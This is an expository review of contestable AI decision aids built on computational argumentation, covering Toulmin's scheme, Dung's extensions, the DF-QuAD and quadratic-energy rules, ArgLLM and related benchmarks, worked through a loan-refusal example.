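# Letting users contest AI recommendations argument by argument

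## What it means to dispute one argument instead of the whole recommendation

AI decision aids are software that recommends decisions, such as granting a loan or prescribing a drug. Most let a person only follow or refuse the recommendation. Research on contestable AI looks for ways to let people object on stated grounds and have the decision reconsidered, which European data protection law already provides for in some automated decisions. Some of this research uses computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as separate arguments that support or attack one another. Such a system shows the arguments behind its recommendation and the premises of each argument (the statements of fact, rule or value it rests on). A user can dispute a single premise, and the system then recomputes the recommendation.

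A small invented bank shows what there is to dispute. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, describe a lending model that holds two facts about each applicant, whether she has a job and whether she has taken career breaks. It applies three rules:

- employed and no career breaks → continuously employed
- continuously employed → loan
- not continuously employed → no loan

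Suppose an applicant has a job but once took parental leave. Her file shows a break, so the model cannot classify her as continuously employed. The usual reading of such rules treats anything the model cannot establish as false, so the bank turns her down.

An applicant who is refused a loan can object without an explanation, since she can hold that she deserves the loan whatever the model's reasons were. If she learns that her career breaks decided the matter, she can dispute that reason specifically. Leofante and colleagues imagine an applicant who shows that her employer encouraged the breaks for training.

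She could also object to the model's inference from "took leave" to "not continuously employed". She would then accept that she took leave, and might also accept that a bank should want continuous employment, but dispute how the model applied that rule to her.

Somebody could instead object to the rule as it applies to everyone. A bank manager or regulator who read the model might notice that its definition of continuous employment allows no breaks, or might doubt that continuous employment should decide a loan application. Unlike a local challenge, which changes the result in one case, a global challenge like this changes the shared reasoning and so affects later applicants too.

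Leofante and colleagues set aside the simplest complaint, that the file is wrong and the applicant never took a break. They call it trivial because correcting the input doesn't change the model. Their logic is fair, but this may be the hardest error for an applicant to find if she has never seen her file.

### Why a list of features is a weaker ground than the rule

Many popular explanation methods would give this applicant less information than the rule does. LIME and SHAP, for example, estimate how far each input pushed the output up or down. From them she would learn that career breaks counted against her. She could argue that they should count for less, but she would have to guess why they counted at all. The model might treat breaks as a sign of lost income, which would make her savings relevant, or as a sign of something else. The rule shows her that any break cancels continuity, whatever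 its cause, so she can object that this penalises people who take parental leave and propose an exception that would fix it.

A counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, is also inadequate here. "Without the career break, you would have received the loan" is true, but it doesn't help a parent contest the refusal. Such statements suit advice on recourse. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to revoke a past one. They define a decision as contestable when the affected person has enough information to demand its revocation.

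Common explanation methods fall short of that standard, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the reason in a set of theorems. Suppose a counterfactual shows that someone almost identical to our applicant would have received the loan, and suppose that two people so alike ought to receive the same decision. The model has then made a mistake about one of them, but it may be the other person, who perhaps should also have been refused. The paper proves related results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for a few feature values sufficient to fix the output. In each case, a clash between the explanation and a correct human intuition shows an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but not necessarily in the case itself. Most predictive models err somewhere, so a bank could admit such an error and still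 keep its decision.

They identify three kinds of evidence that should move a bank committed to its own standards. One is false information in the file. Another is relevant evidence that the model never took into account, such as the employer's letter about training. The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models, and it comes with a formula. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, so the same process could have produced many models that perform about equally well. If the file is accurate, the chance that a model drawn at random from this set is wrong about an applicant satisfies

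$$P(\text{wrong}) \geq \min\{P(\text{grant}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}$$

where the right-hand side compares the shares of models that would grant and refuse her the loan. If 30 in 100 would grant it, the chance of error is at least 30 percent, because either those 30 are wrong or the other 70 are.

All of this holds the bank to its own aim of lending to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to the aim or to the standard. The parental leave objection could be of either sort. The applicant might mean that leave does not predict default, which the bank could check against its records. Or she might mean that the bank should not hold leave against anyone even if it does predict default, which repayment data cannot settle. Seeing the rule at least lets her say which she means.

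### Who objects, and what they need

Both the loan officer and the applicant might want to dispute the career-break rule. The officer, who is the decision-maker, sees many files, knows the bank's policy, and can override a recommendation, that is, decide differently with or without giving a reason. But the officer usually does not know why this applicant has a gap in her record. The applicant, who is the affected person, knows why, but she sees only her own case, cannot tell how the model treats others, and can only ask somebody else to change the result.

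She also carries more of the burden, because she has to detect the error herself when she disputes a single decision. Judging whether a model is reliable overall takes statistical expertise, and Huang and Grote assign that job to developers and institutions. They doubt that ready-made counterfactuals help her much in finding an error, particularly when the fault lies in the data or the computation, and they suggest letting her ask the model a limited number of her own what-if questions. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend the same access, and would also show her the information the bank used. In the loan example, one query would be enough to reveal that the break decided the case, but it would not reveal the definition of continuity behind it.

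People often need more than access to a model to contest its recommendations. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) observes that contesting AI often takes legal, technical and organisational resources that many affected people lack, and recommends collective routes such as class actions. An editing screen that suits a doctor may therefore not help the patient, so evidence about one kind of user is weak evidence about the other.

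Leofante and colleagues argue that a contestable system needs four parts, whoever objects. It needs an *explanation*, which here is the rules as they applied to this applicant. The person objecting needs *grounds*, such as proof that the break was parental leave. The two sides need *interaction*, which could be a conversation or a structured exchange of messages. The system also needs a means of *redress*, because without one the applicant would be better informed but still have no loan. For example, the bank might rewrite its definition so that breaks for training or parental leave no longer interrupt continuity.

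The explanation should also be faithful, stating the reasons that produced the output rather than reasons composed afterwards. Leofante and colleagues add that it should be robust, because otherwise two applicants with nearly identical files could receive quite different explanations for the same refusal.

### From Toulmin to argumentative decision-making

The usual starting point for breaking an argument into parts is Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which Verheij (2009) summarises for computer scientists in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. In Toulmin's example, the *claim* is that a man called Harry is a British subject, and the *datum* is that he was born in Bermuda. The *warrant*, which justifies the step from datum to claim, is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The nationality statutes are the warrant's *backing*. A *qualifier*,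 "presumably", marks the strength of the conclusion, and a *rebuttal* is a circumstance that would defeat it, such as Harry having become a naturalised American.

Toulmin separated these parts of an argument because people challenge them in different ways, as the loan case shows. If an applicant says that parental leave is different, that is a rebuttal, and the warrant still applies to other career breaks. An applicant who says that career breaks don't help predict repayment is disputing the warrant itself, and therefore every refusal that depends on it.

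Early expert systems had no such structure. They explained a conclusion by printing the chain of rules that led to it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon recall in *Argumentation Schemes in AI and Law* that these explanations were stilted and full of needless detail. Negative conclusions, such as the refused loan, were especially hard to explain because they rested on the absence of a proof, which a program cannot show. In the late 1980s, several researchers independently turned to Toulmin's scheme as a better way to present legal arguments.

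The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton then supplied a catalogue of objections. Walton described argument schemes, which are everyday patterns of argument that justify a presumption without proving anything, and attached to each a set of critical questions. In the scheme for expert opinion, E is an expert on a subject, E asserts A, and A belongs to that subject, so presumably A is true. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list six questions for it:

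- How credible is E as an expert?
- Is E an expert in the right field?
- Does what E said imply A?
- Is E reliable?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does evidence support A?

When a person relies on an expert's opinion, asking a critical question about it casts doubt on the conclusion until the question is answered satisfactorily. A person who follows a bare recommendation relies on software in much the same way, and most of the questions they can ask concern the source. Once the system sets out its arguments, they can also ask questions specific to each one.

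PARMENIDES, a University of Liverpool website, offered this approach to citizens. The paper *PARMENIDES* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) uses the case for Britain going to war with Iraq in 2003 as its example. The site set out the justification in four parts: the current situation, the situation after the action, the desirable features of that new situation, and the social goals those features promote. The group had earlier identified 15 ways to attack such a justification (34 counting variants) and written a program in which users chose among such attacks. Casual users struggled with that earlier program, finding it almost as hard to choose the right attack as to put the objection into words.

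PARMENIDES therefore covers only six of the attacks and turns them into a fixed series of simple questions. Citizens say whether they share the stated values, whether the consequences would promote those values, and whether the action has side effects that harm them. They also say whether the action would have the claimed consequences, whether something else would achieve them, and whether the description of the current situation is right. Citizens who dispute what a question presupposes can tick "not applicable". For example, someone who believed that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction could hardly agree or disagree that an invasion would remove them.

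A yes-or-no poll on the Iraq war would have lumped together people who thought there were no weapons and people who thought Saddam Hussein would disarm without an invasion. PARMENIDES could distinguish these groups, but it did not recompute anything from their answers. It stored the answers in a database, where a moderator could consider citizens' additions and the policy's proponents could see which elements they needed to justify better or "put more persuasively". A government could use that information to improve its policy or just the wording.

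Later tools kept the simple questions but let people dispute more. Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Towards a Structured Online Consultation Tool*, connected survey answers to a framework for automated reasoning about arguments and counterarguments. Gordon (2013), in *Structured Consultation with Argument Graphs*, collected reactions to the arguments on all sides of a debate, whereas the Liverpool tools had presented one party's position.

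People still had to write the arguments by hand until large language models could draft them. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose having a language model draft the arguments and a separate program calculate which to accept, commonly using an argument graph with numerical strengths. In their medical example, the system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition effectively. If a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, the program recalculates, and the recommendation may change to avoiding the drug.

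*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single recommendation with a ranking of options and letting users challenge the evidence, its weight or the ranking itself. *OmouAI* (2026) applies to public policy and uses simulated stakeholders and experts who argue with the user. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents Toulmin's six parts of an argument as an editable graph, so a user can accept the evidence and still question the warrant. The language model may suggest changes to the graph, but they take effect only if a person accepts them.

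There is little evidence behind these proposals. Vink and colleagues tested their system with four experts, while Yin and colleagues wrote a position paper. Vasileiou and colleagues, who wrote a research agenda, acknowledge that nobody yet knows how easily people can find and correct mistakes in such a system, or whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work unaided.

### Four conditions, and what happens when one fails

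For the disputing of single arguments to improve oversight, four things have to be true:

1. The stated arguments produce the recommendation.
2. People dispute false premises more than true ones.
3. Sound objections change the result and unsound ones do not.
4. Corrections reach later cases.

If one of them fails, contestation can turn into ritual review, in which somebody follows the procedure and answers the objection, but the answer does not depend on whether the objection is sound. Organisations have a motive to settle for this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) notes, drawing on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, that they can win deference by showcasing procedures "that change little on the ground".

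Suppose the model refused our applicant because of her postcode, and the career-break rule is an explanation made up afterwards. She proves that the break was parental leave, and the bank strikes out the premise. Whether she is still refused depends on reasons unconnected with what she proved. Yin and colleagues point out that explanations are faithful by definition when the argument graph is itself the model. The danger is greatest in systems that attach arguments to a decision another process has already made.

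Even when the arguments are faithful, people still have to be able to find the bad ones. If applicants and loan officers challenge true premises as readily as false ones, their objections don't show where the errors are. False premises that nobody challenges also stay in place, however good the review is.

A system can fail the requirement on results by rejecting every objection, like the familiar bank that never changes its decision, or by accepting every objection. The second kind of system looks responsive, but its answers depend no more on who is right. Recomputing the recommendation doesn't prevent this. The program that flips the drug recommendation would do so whether or not the patient actually had the contraindication, so someone has to check the premise that the user adds.

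The failure is less obvious when corrections do not reach later cases. The bank could accept our applicant's sound objection and grant her the loan as an exception, but leave its rule alone and refuse the next parent who applies. Applicants who do not object would still be judged by a rule the bank has already seen to be wrong. Some designs keep corrections local on purpose. Vink and colleagues confine them to the individual analysis so that the record extracted from the source documents stays intact. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) instead applies corrections to a shared framework, and changes prompted by one patient's case also improved the recommendations across the full dataset.

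## How an argument graph recomputes a recommendation, and what has been proved

When someone disputes an argument, a contestable system needs a rule for working out what else has to change. Most current rules build on a theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which covers only arguments that attack one another. Later researchers added supporting arguments and numerical strengths, and some recent systems use a language model to supply both the arguments and their strengths. Researchers have also proved results about how these systems respond to objections, but these results guarantee less than one might expect.

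### Arguments that attack one another

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) wanted to formalise the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". The paper's example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I says that A's government is blocking negotiations by not recognising I's government. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. I answers that A's government is terrorist, which would justify not recognising it.

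Dung turns this into a graph with three arguments. I's opening argument and A's reply attack each other, and I's terrorism charge attacks A's reply. The theory uses only the attacks between arguments, not their content. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set is *admissible* if its members do not attack one another and it defends them all. Dung calls the largest admissible sets *preferred extensions*. This graph has only one, which contains both of I's arguments.

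A more cautious procedure starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds whatever those defend, and repeats until nothing is left to add. The result is the *grounded extension*. In the quarrel, nothing attacks the terrorism charge, so the procedure adds it first. The charge attacks A's reply and so defends I's opening argument, which the procedure adds next.

Suppose A then produces evidence that the charge is false. Nothing attacks this evidence, so the procedure accepts it and rejects the charge. I's opening argument and A's reply still attack each other, but no accepted argument now attacks either one. The cautious procedure therefore accepts neither, and there are two preferred extensions, one for each side. A's objection has changed the result from a win for I to a tie, although neither side has added anything about recognition.

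This method can already recompute a conclusion after an objection, but it is crude for a bank because it can only accept or reject each argument, and a weak reason defeats another argument as completely as a strong one. It also cannot represent reasons in favour, such as the applicant's steady job.

### Support links, base scores and the DF-QuAD rule

An argument graph, or quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), consists of a set of arguments, the attack and support links between them, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before other arguments affect it. A rule called a *gradual semantics* then calculates every argument's final strength.

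Most of the systems discussed here use a rule called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed it for problems such as whether a building's management system or its occupants should control the ventilation. Under an earlier rule, an option with very strong attackers and no supporters might have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could make that strength jump to a fairly high value. In a system for contesting decisions, such a jump would let a feeble objection overturn a well-founded result.

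DF-QuAD first combines the strengths $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of an argument's attackers into one number:

$$v_a = 1 - (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdots(1-a_n)$$

This is also the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. Two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, and an argument without attackers has $v_a = 0$. The rule combines the supporters into $v_s$ in exactly the same way. The difference between the two numbers then moves the base score $\tau$ to the final strength $\sigma$:

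$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau - \tau\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \geq v_s \\ \tau + (1-\tau)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a \end{cases}$$

If the attackers' combined strength exceeds the supporters' by 0.3, the argument loses 30 percent of its base score. If the supporters' combined strength is greater by 0.3, the argument's strength rises 30 percent of the way from its base score to 1. The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose final strength is their base score, and works inwards to the claim.

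### From a language model to a decision

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, attached this rule to a language model. Their system, ArgLLM, judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim. The prompt asks for a single short argument each time, and lets the model return nothing if it finds no convincing one.
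2. A model scores each argument. In their experiments the language model did this too, giving its confidence from 0 to 100 percent that the argument makes a compelling case.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength. If this exceeds 0.5, the system labels the claim true.

The smallest graphs in the experiments contained the claim, one supporter and one attacker. In the larger graphs, each of those two arguments also had its own supporter and attacker, making seven arguments including the claim. The model gave every supporter and attacker a starting score. The claim either got its score the same way or started at a neutral 0.5.

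The loan applicant from the previous section can show how this works. Let the claim be that the bank should lend to her, with a neutral base score of 0.5. The attacking argument, with a score of 0.9, is that her career break makes her income unreliable. The supporting argument, with a score of 0.6, is that she has a job. The attacker is ahead by 0.3, so the claim's final strength is

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.6) = 0.35$$

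and the bank refuses.

One way the applicant can contest this is to dispute the attacker's score, on the ground that parental leave is a weak predictor of future income. If the bank lowers that score from 0.9 to 0.5, the supporter's score is 0.1 higher than the attacker's. The claim's score then rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, and she gets the loan.

She can instead leave the score unchanged and add a counter-argument, such as that she returned to the same employer after her leave. If the counter-argument has a strength of 0.5, it halves the attacker's strength from 0.9 to 0.45. The supporter is then stronger by 0.15, so the claim's strength rises to 0.575, which also reverses the decision.

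Freedman and colleagues give a real case with the same change of score, in which the language model Mixtral wrote a fallacious argument against a true claim and scored it at 0.9, so the system labelled the claim false. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the label. In another of their examples, a user reverses the label by adding a supporting argument. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) turns the method into an interactive tool in which users can attach new arguments to any part of the graph. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* also builds on the method, using DF-QuAD on a separate tree of arguments for each option. ArgLLM builds a new graph for every claim, so a correction to one graph doesn't carry over to other claims.

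### What the two contestability properties guarantee

Freedman and colleagues prove two results about DF-QuAD, both of which depend on the distinction between *pro* and *con* arguments. An argument is pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attack links, and con if the number is odd. The applicant's counter-argument is pro because it attacks an argument that attacks the claim.

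*Base score contestability* means that raising a pro argument's base score never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising a con argument's base score never increases it. *Argument relation contestability* means that adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

The proof follows the path from the disputed argument to the claim. Raising an argument's base score cannot reduce its own strength. A support link passes the change on in the same direction, while an attack link reverses it. A pro argument's path has an even number of attack links, so the reversals cancel and raising its score cannot weaken the claim. The result for new arguments follows because adding one has the same effect as raising its score from 0.

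So an objection never backfires, which matters because an applicant who proves that her break was parental leave should at least not end up worse off. But the two properties don't guarantee that an objection will have any effect. A rule that always returned the claim's base score, whatever the arguments, would satisfy both. Freedman and colleagues write that changing the graph "will have a measurable effect on the output", which is more than these two properties establish.

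DF-QuAD does respond in most cases, but not in all. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, prove that one attacker of strength 1 saturates the combined attack, whatever else is in it. Suppose the bank has two arguments against the applicant, one at strength 1 and the other, about her career break, at 0.6. Together they come to

$$1 - (1-1)(1-0.6) = 1$$

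With the supporter still at 0.6, the claim's final strength is 0.3. If she refutes the career-break argument completely and the bank deletes it, the combined attack is still 1, so the claim stays at 0.3.

DF-QuAD saturates only if a score somewhere in the graph is exactly 0 or 1. Otherwise, its result always changes at least a little, but the change can be so small that the applicant could fairly say nothing had happened. For example, if the stronger attacker has a score of 0.99 instead of 1, deleting the other one raises the claim's score only from 0.302 to 0.305.

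### A stricter guarantee, and a less responsive rule

An alternative called the quadratic energy model avoids saturation. As Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, describes it, attackers push an argument's strength towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and a kind of gravity pulls it back to its base score. The rule adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers to get an energy $E$. The final strength is

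$$\sigma = \tau + (1-\tau)\,h(E) - \tau\,h(-E), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\max\{x,0\}^2}{1+\max\{x,0\}^2}$$

The rule adds the attackers' strengths together, so each attacker affects the result even when another has a strength of 1. In the saturated example, deleting the career-break argument she objected to now raises the claim's strength from 0.25 to 0.43, which is still not enough for her to get the loan.

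Freedman and colleagues prove that quadratic energy satisfies strict versions of both properties. Strengthening a pro argument must raise the claim's strength and strengthening a con argument must lower it, unless the claim already has a strength of 1. There are a few other exceptions. For example, an argument with a base score of 0 and no supporters cannot get any weaker, so strengthening its attackers has no effect. The strict guarantee holds when every base score is strictly between 0 and 1.

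One might conclude that a bank should prefer quadratic energy, since it has the stronger theorem. The original loan example points the other way:

| Change to the graph | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 (refuse) | 0.459 (refuse) |
| Lower the attacker from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.55 (lend) | 0.505 (lend) |
| Add a counter-argument of strength 0.5 | 0.575 (lend) | 0.493 (refuse) |

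Under quadratic energy, the applicant's counter-argument moves the result in her favor, as the theorem requires, but she is still refused. The counter-argument reduces the attacker's strength only from 0.9 to 0.72, which still exceeds her supporting argument's 0.6. To reverse the decision, the counter-argument would need a strength above 0.71, whereas under DF-QuAD it would only need to be above one third.

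The gap is widest for the strongest objections. A counter-argument of strength 1 reduces the strength of an attacker with no supporters to 0 under DF-QuAD, but only halves it under quadratic energy. Under quadratic energy, an argument that a user has conclusively refuted may therefore still outweigh everything on her side. Setting the refuted argument's base score to 0 would remove it under either rule, so the outcome can depend on whether the interface lets her change base scores or only add counter-arguments.

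Freedman and colleagues found that the two rules were about equally accurate on their test claims before any user contested anything, so benchmark scores don't show which rule is better. When a neutral claim has one supporting argument and one attacking argument, the result under either rule depends only on which argument is stronger, so the rules must agree.

The rules can differ a good deal on how strong a claim is. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) consider a claim about AI and employment with a base score of 0.5, an attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD and 0.37 under quadratic energy. They find odd behaviour in both rules. Under DF-QuAD, a single unopposed attacker of strength 1 reduces a claim to 0 whatever its base score. Under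 quadratic energy, two attackers against no supporters have the same effect as 102 attackers against 100 supporters, if all have a strength of 1, because only the difference between the two sides counts. Their proposed replacement also takes the totals into account, so a nearly even debate leaves the claim near its base score.

There may be no correct choice of rule. But each rule sets how good an objection must be to succeed, and the person who contests a decision will probably never hear that somebody chose the rule.

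### Shared premises and circular disputes

Freedman and colleagues' proofs cover only trees, in which each argument has exactly one path to the claim, but a single fact often bears on a decision in more than one way. Yin, Potyka and colleagues give an example about the film *The Town* in *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*. Of two judgements, one about the acting and one about the writing, the argument "Ben Affleck" supports one and attacks the other. Strengthening this argument pushes the film's rating up along one path and down along the other. The overall effect can change direction as the argument gets stronger, so it no longer makes sense to call the argument pro or con.

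Circular disputes are harder still. I and A attacked each other's arguments, as people in a dispute usually do, and in a graph with such loops all the strengths have to be updated repeatedly until they settle. Yin and colleagues note that for some graphs they never do, which leaves the result undefined. A designer can choose a rule that is certain to settle, but *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (Potyka, 2019) shows that rules with this guarantee are less able to move strengths away from their base scores. The same paper shows that updating the strengths continuously, instead of in separate steps, can avoid this trade-off, and Yin and colleagues report that it has worked in every known case.

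### Working backwards from the result

Sometimes users know that the result is wrong but not which argument to dispute, and they want to find out what would have to change. Yin and colleagues call this the *contestability problem*: given a desired final strength for the claim, find weights for the links in the graph that produce it.

Yin and colleagues work with graphs in which every argument has a base score and every link has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength that passes along the link. They describe the base score as prior belief in an argument and the link weight as the argument's relevance. An applicant who admits that she took a career break but denies that it matters is disputing a link weight.

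The loan graph is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose both links start with a weight of 1. The claim's strength is highest, at 0.8, when the support link has a weight of 1 and the attack link has a weight of 0. It is lowest, at 0.05, when those weights are swapped. Yin and colleagues prove that a similar method finds the extremes in any graph without loops, and that every value in between can be reached if the rule is continuous. The applicant can therefore ask for a strength of 0.55, but no choice of weights will give her 0.9.

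To see which link to change, they calculate a gradient for each one, which is the rate at which the claim's strength changes as the link's weight changes. In the loan graph the gradient is −0.45 for the attack link and 0.3 for the support link. The support link already has its maximum weight, so the career-break link is the one to reduce. The claim has to rise by 0.2, and

$$0.2 \div 0.45 \approx 0.44$$

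so lowering the attack link's weight from 1 to about 0.56 gives 0.55. Reducing it to 0.22 while halving the support link's weight gives 0.55 as well. There are usually many solutions, and the calculation does not show which of them is reasonable.

In larger graphs the gradients change as the weights do, so Yin and colleagues search in rounds. In each round, their program changes each weight by 0.00001 and measures the effect on the claim's strength. It then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their gradients, keeping them between 0 and 1. The search stops when the claim's strength is within 0.01 of the target. If that hasn't happened after 1,000 rounds, the program tries again from a different starting point.

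They tested the program on randomly generated graphs. Some had the sparse structure of a film recommender, with 10 to 100 arguments, and others resembled small neural networks, with up to 904 links. The program reached the target every time. It took under 1.5 seconds on average for the recommender graphs and at most 12.5 seconds on average for the denser ones. The target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution always existed. The tests involved no human participants and measured only how well the program searches.

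One example in the paper shows why the attainable range matters. In it, a user thinks a film's rating of 0.827 is too high and would prefer 0.3. Acting is the criterion with the most influence, with a gradient of 0.024, ahead of themes at 0.017. But removing the acting link entirely lowers the rating only to 0.802.

No choice of link weights could bring the rating down to 0.3. The rule in this example adds the net support to the log-odds of the film's base score, $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$. Acting and themes have strengths of only 0.168 and 0.121, and the single attacker, writing, has 0.02. Even with no support and the attack at full weight, the rating stays above 0.77. Almost all of it comes from the film's base score, which the user cannot change with this method.

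Other researchers have instead started from a desired order of strength among the arguments and worked backwards to base scores that produce it, which they call the *inverse problem*. A user might then say which of two arguments should come out stronger without giving any numbers. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022) shows that suitable base scores exist under some rules but not others. For one class of rules, Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics*, replaced the numerical search with a direct method that is guaranteed to find a solution quickly. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) compares the inverse problem with finding base scores that give one argument a chosen final strength.

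Working backwards makes sense for film recommendations because the weights represent the user's own tastes, on which the user is the authority, and a disappointing recommendation is evidence that the system has got those tastes wrong. When a loan is refused, though, the applicant's wish for 0.55 is no evidence that she deserves it, and the program would find weights for an undeserving applicant just as easily. A bank could also use it to find weights that justify a refusal it had already decided on. Those weights would pass for a faithful explanation because they would in fact produce the refusal. Yin and colleagues warn that their method "could be exploited to covertly steer outcomes without user awareness", and they call for ways to track and expose such changes.

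### What the proofs leave out

The theorems don't take into account whether an argument is true, so they cannot show that only sound objections change the result. The applicant's counter-argument raises the claim to 0.575 even if she never returned to her employer.

The outcome then depends on who sets the strength of the counter-argument. If the applicant sets it, she can choose 1, which raises the claim to 0.8, and anyone who knows to do this gets a loan. The bank could have the language model set it instead. Under DF-QuAD, a score of 0.3 would leave her refused and a score of 0.4 would get her the loan, so the model's score would in effect decide whether an objection to its own argument succeeds. A loan officer could also check her employment record and set the score accordingly. That seems the best option, but the soundness of the result would then depend on an ordinary human review,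 which the graph can only help to focus.

An applicant can also win without being right by repeating an argument, because DF-QuAD combines arguments as though they were independent. Suppose her counter-argument has a strength of 0.2. Her claim then has a strength of 0.44, below the 0.5 threshold, and she is refused. If she enters the same counter-argument again in different words, the two copies combine to 0.36, the attacker falls to 0.576, and the claim passes 0.5. Under quadratic energy she would need four copies. Neither rule detects that the copies make the same point, so somebody has to notice it.

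The bank's side of the graph has a similar weakness. The bank refused the applicant a loan because the career-break argument scored 0.9, and she would have received the loan if it had scored 0.59. ArgLLM shows her the score and the exact calculation that followed from it. But a language model produced the score, and no argument in the graph explains why it was 0.9. She could ask the model, though language models often give reasons that do not match how they reached an answer.

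These scores seem fragile. Freedman and colleagues call the strength of an argument "quite subjective" and expect that people would differ widely in scoring the same one, so they judged the scores by whether the system labelled claims correctly and did not compare them with human ratings. In their pilot tests, changing only the wording of the scoring prompt could move average accuracy from 57 to 63 percent, so an applicant might be refused a loan because of how an engineer worded the prompt.

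The claim's own base score can hide even more. Freedman and colleagues' paper opens with the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. With a neutral base score, DF-QuAD would give only 0.575. The claim's base score must therefore have been about 0.71, which would be the model's confidence in it before weighing either argument. A user could delete both arguments and the answer would still be "true". In this version, the result depends only partly on the stated arguments, and the variants that let the model score the claim were generally more accurate.

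*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) avoids this by fixing the claim's starting score at 0.5, which favors neither side, and allowing the answer "uncertain". It also trains the model that writes the arguments, using rewards based on the rule that evaluates them. The arguments for and against the claim still need a source for their own scores.

Base scores do not have to come from a language model. Potyka's tutorial works through a decision about whether to sell shares in an electronics company, using the opinions of several experts, and suggests scoring each opinion by the expert's record. An expert who has been right five times and wrong twice would get

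$$\frac{5+1}{5+1+2+1} \approx 0.67$$

where the extra 1s stop a short record from producing an extreme score. A bank could score the career-break argument in much the same way, from the repayment records of earlier borrowers who had taken breaks. An applicant who thought the score too high would then have something definite to dispute, such as whether people returning from parental leave belong in the same group as people who had lost their jobs.

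## Benchmark tests of systems built to be contested

A hospital might hesitate to use a contestable system that made many more mistakes than an ordinary language model. Researchers have therefore tested such systems on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Most of these tests measure accuracy before anyone has contested anything, so they can show how much accuracy is lost by making a system contestable, but they don't measure the benefits of contesting it.

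### What ArgLLM cost in accuracy

In ArgLLM, the system from the previous section, a language model writes and scores the arguments, and the DF-QuAD rule calculates the answer from those scores. Freedman and colleagues tested it on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covered common misconceptions, another required several steps of reasoning, and the third came from medical board exams. They used seven models from 2023 and 2024, all far weaker than current ones. For comparison, they asked each model for an answer directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, which makes the model reason step by step before answering.

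Averaged over the 21 combinations of model and dataset, chain-of-thought prompting got 68 percent of the claims right and direct questioning got 66 percent. ArgLLM also got 66 percent when the model gave the claim itself a starting score. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, ArgLLM got only 60 percent. On the medical claims it got 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second layer of arguments made little difference.

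Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM performs comparably with chain-of-thought prompting. This is roughly true of the version in which the model scores the claim, but the version that relies entirely on the stated arguments scored about 8 points lower.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Better arguments might close that gap. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had three small models write arguments about claims from the same three collections, merged the arguments into one graph, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, score them. When the claim itself started with a neutral score and there was one layer of arguments, the system got 66 percent right on average. Having GPT-4o mini score the claim as well raised this to 78 percent, but GPT-4o mini got 79 percent without any arguments. The merged graph did better than GPT-4o mini alone on misconceptions (84 percent against 80) and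 worse on medicine (72 against 76), where the small models probably had too little medical knowledge to produce good arguments.

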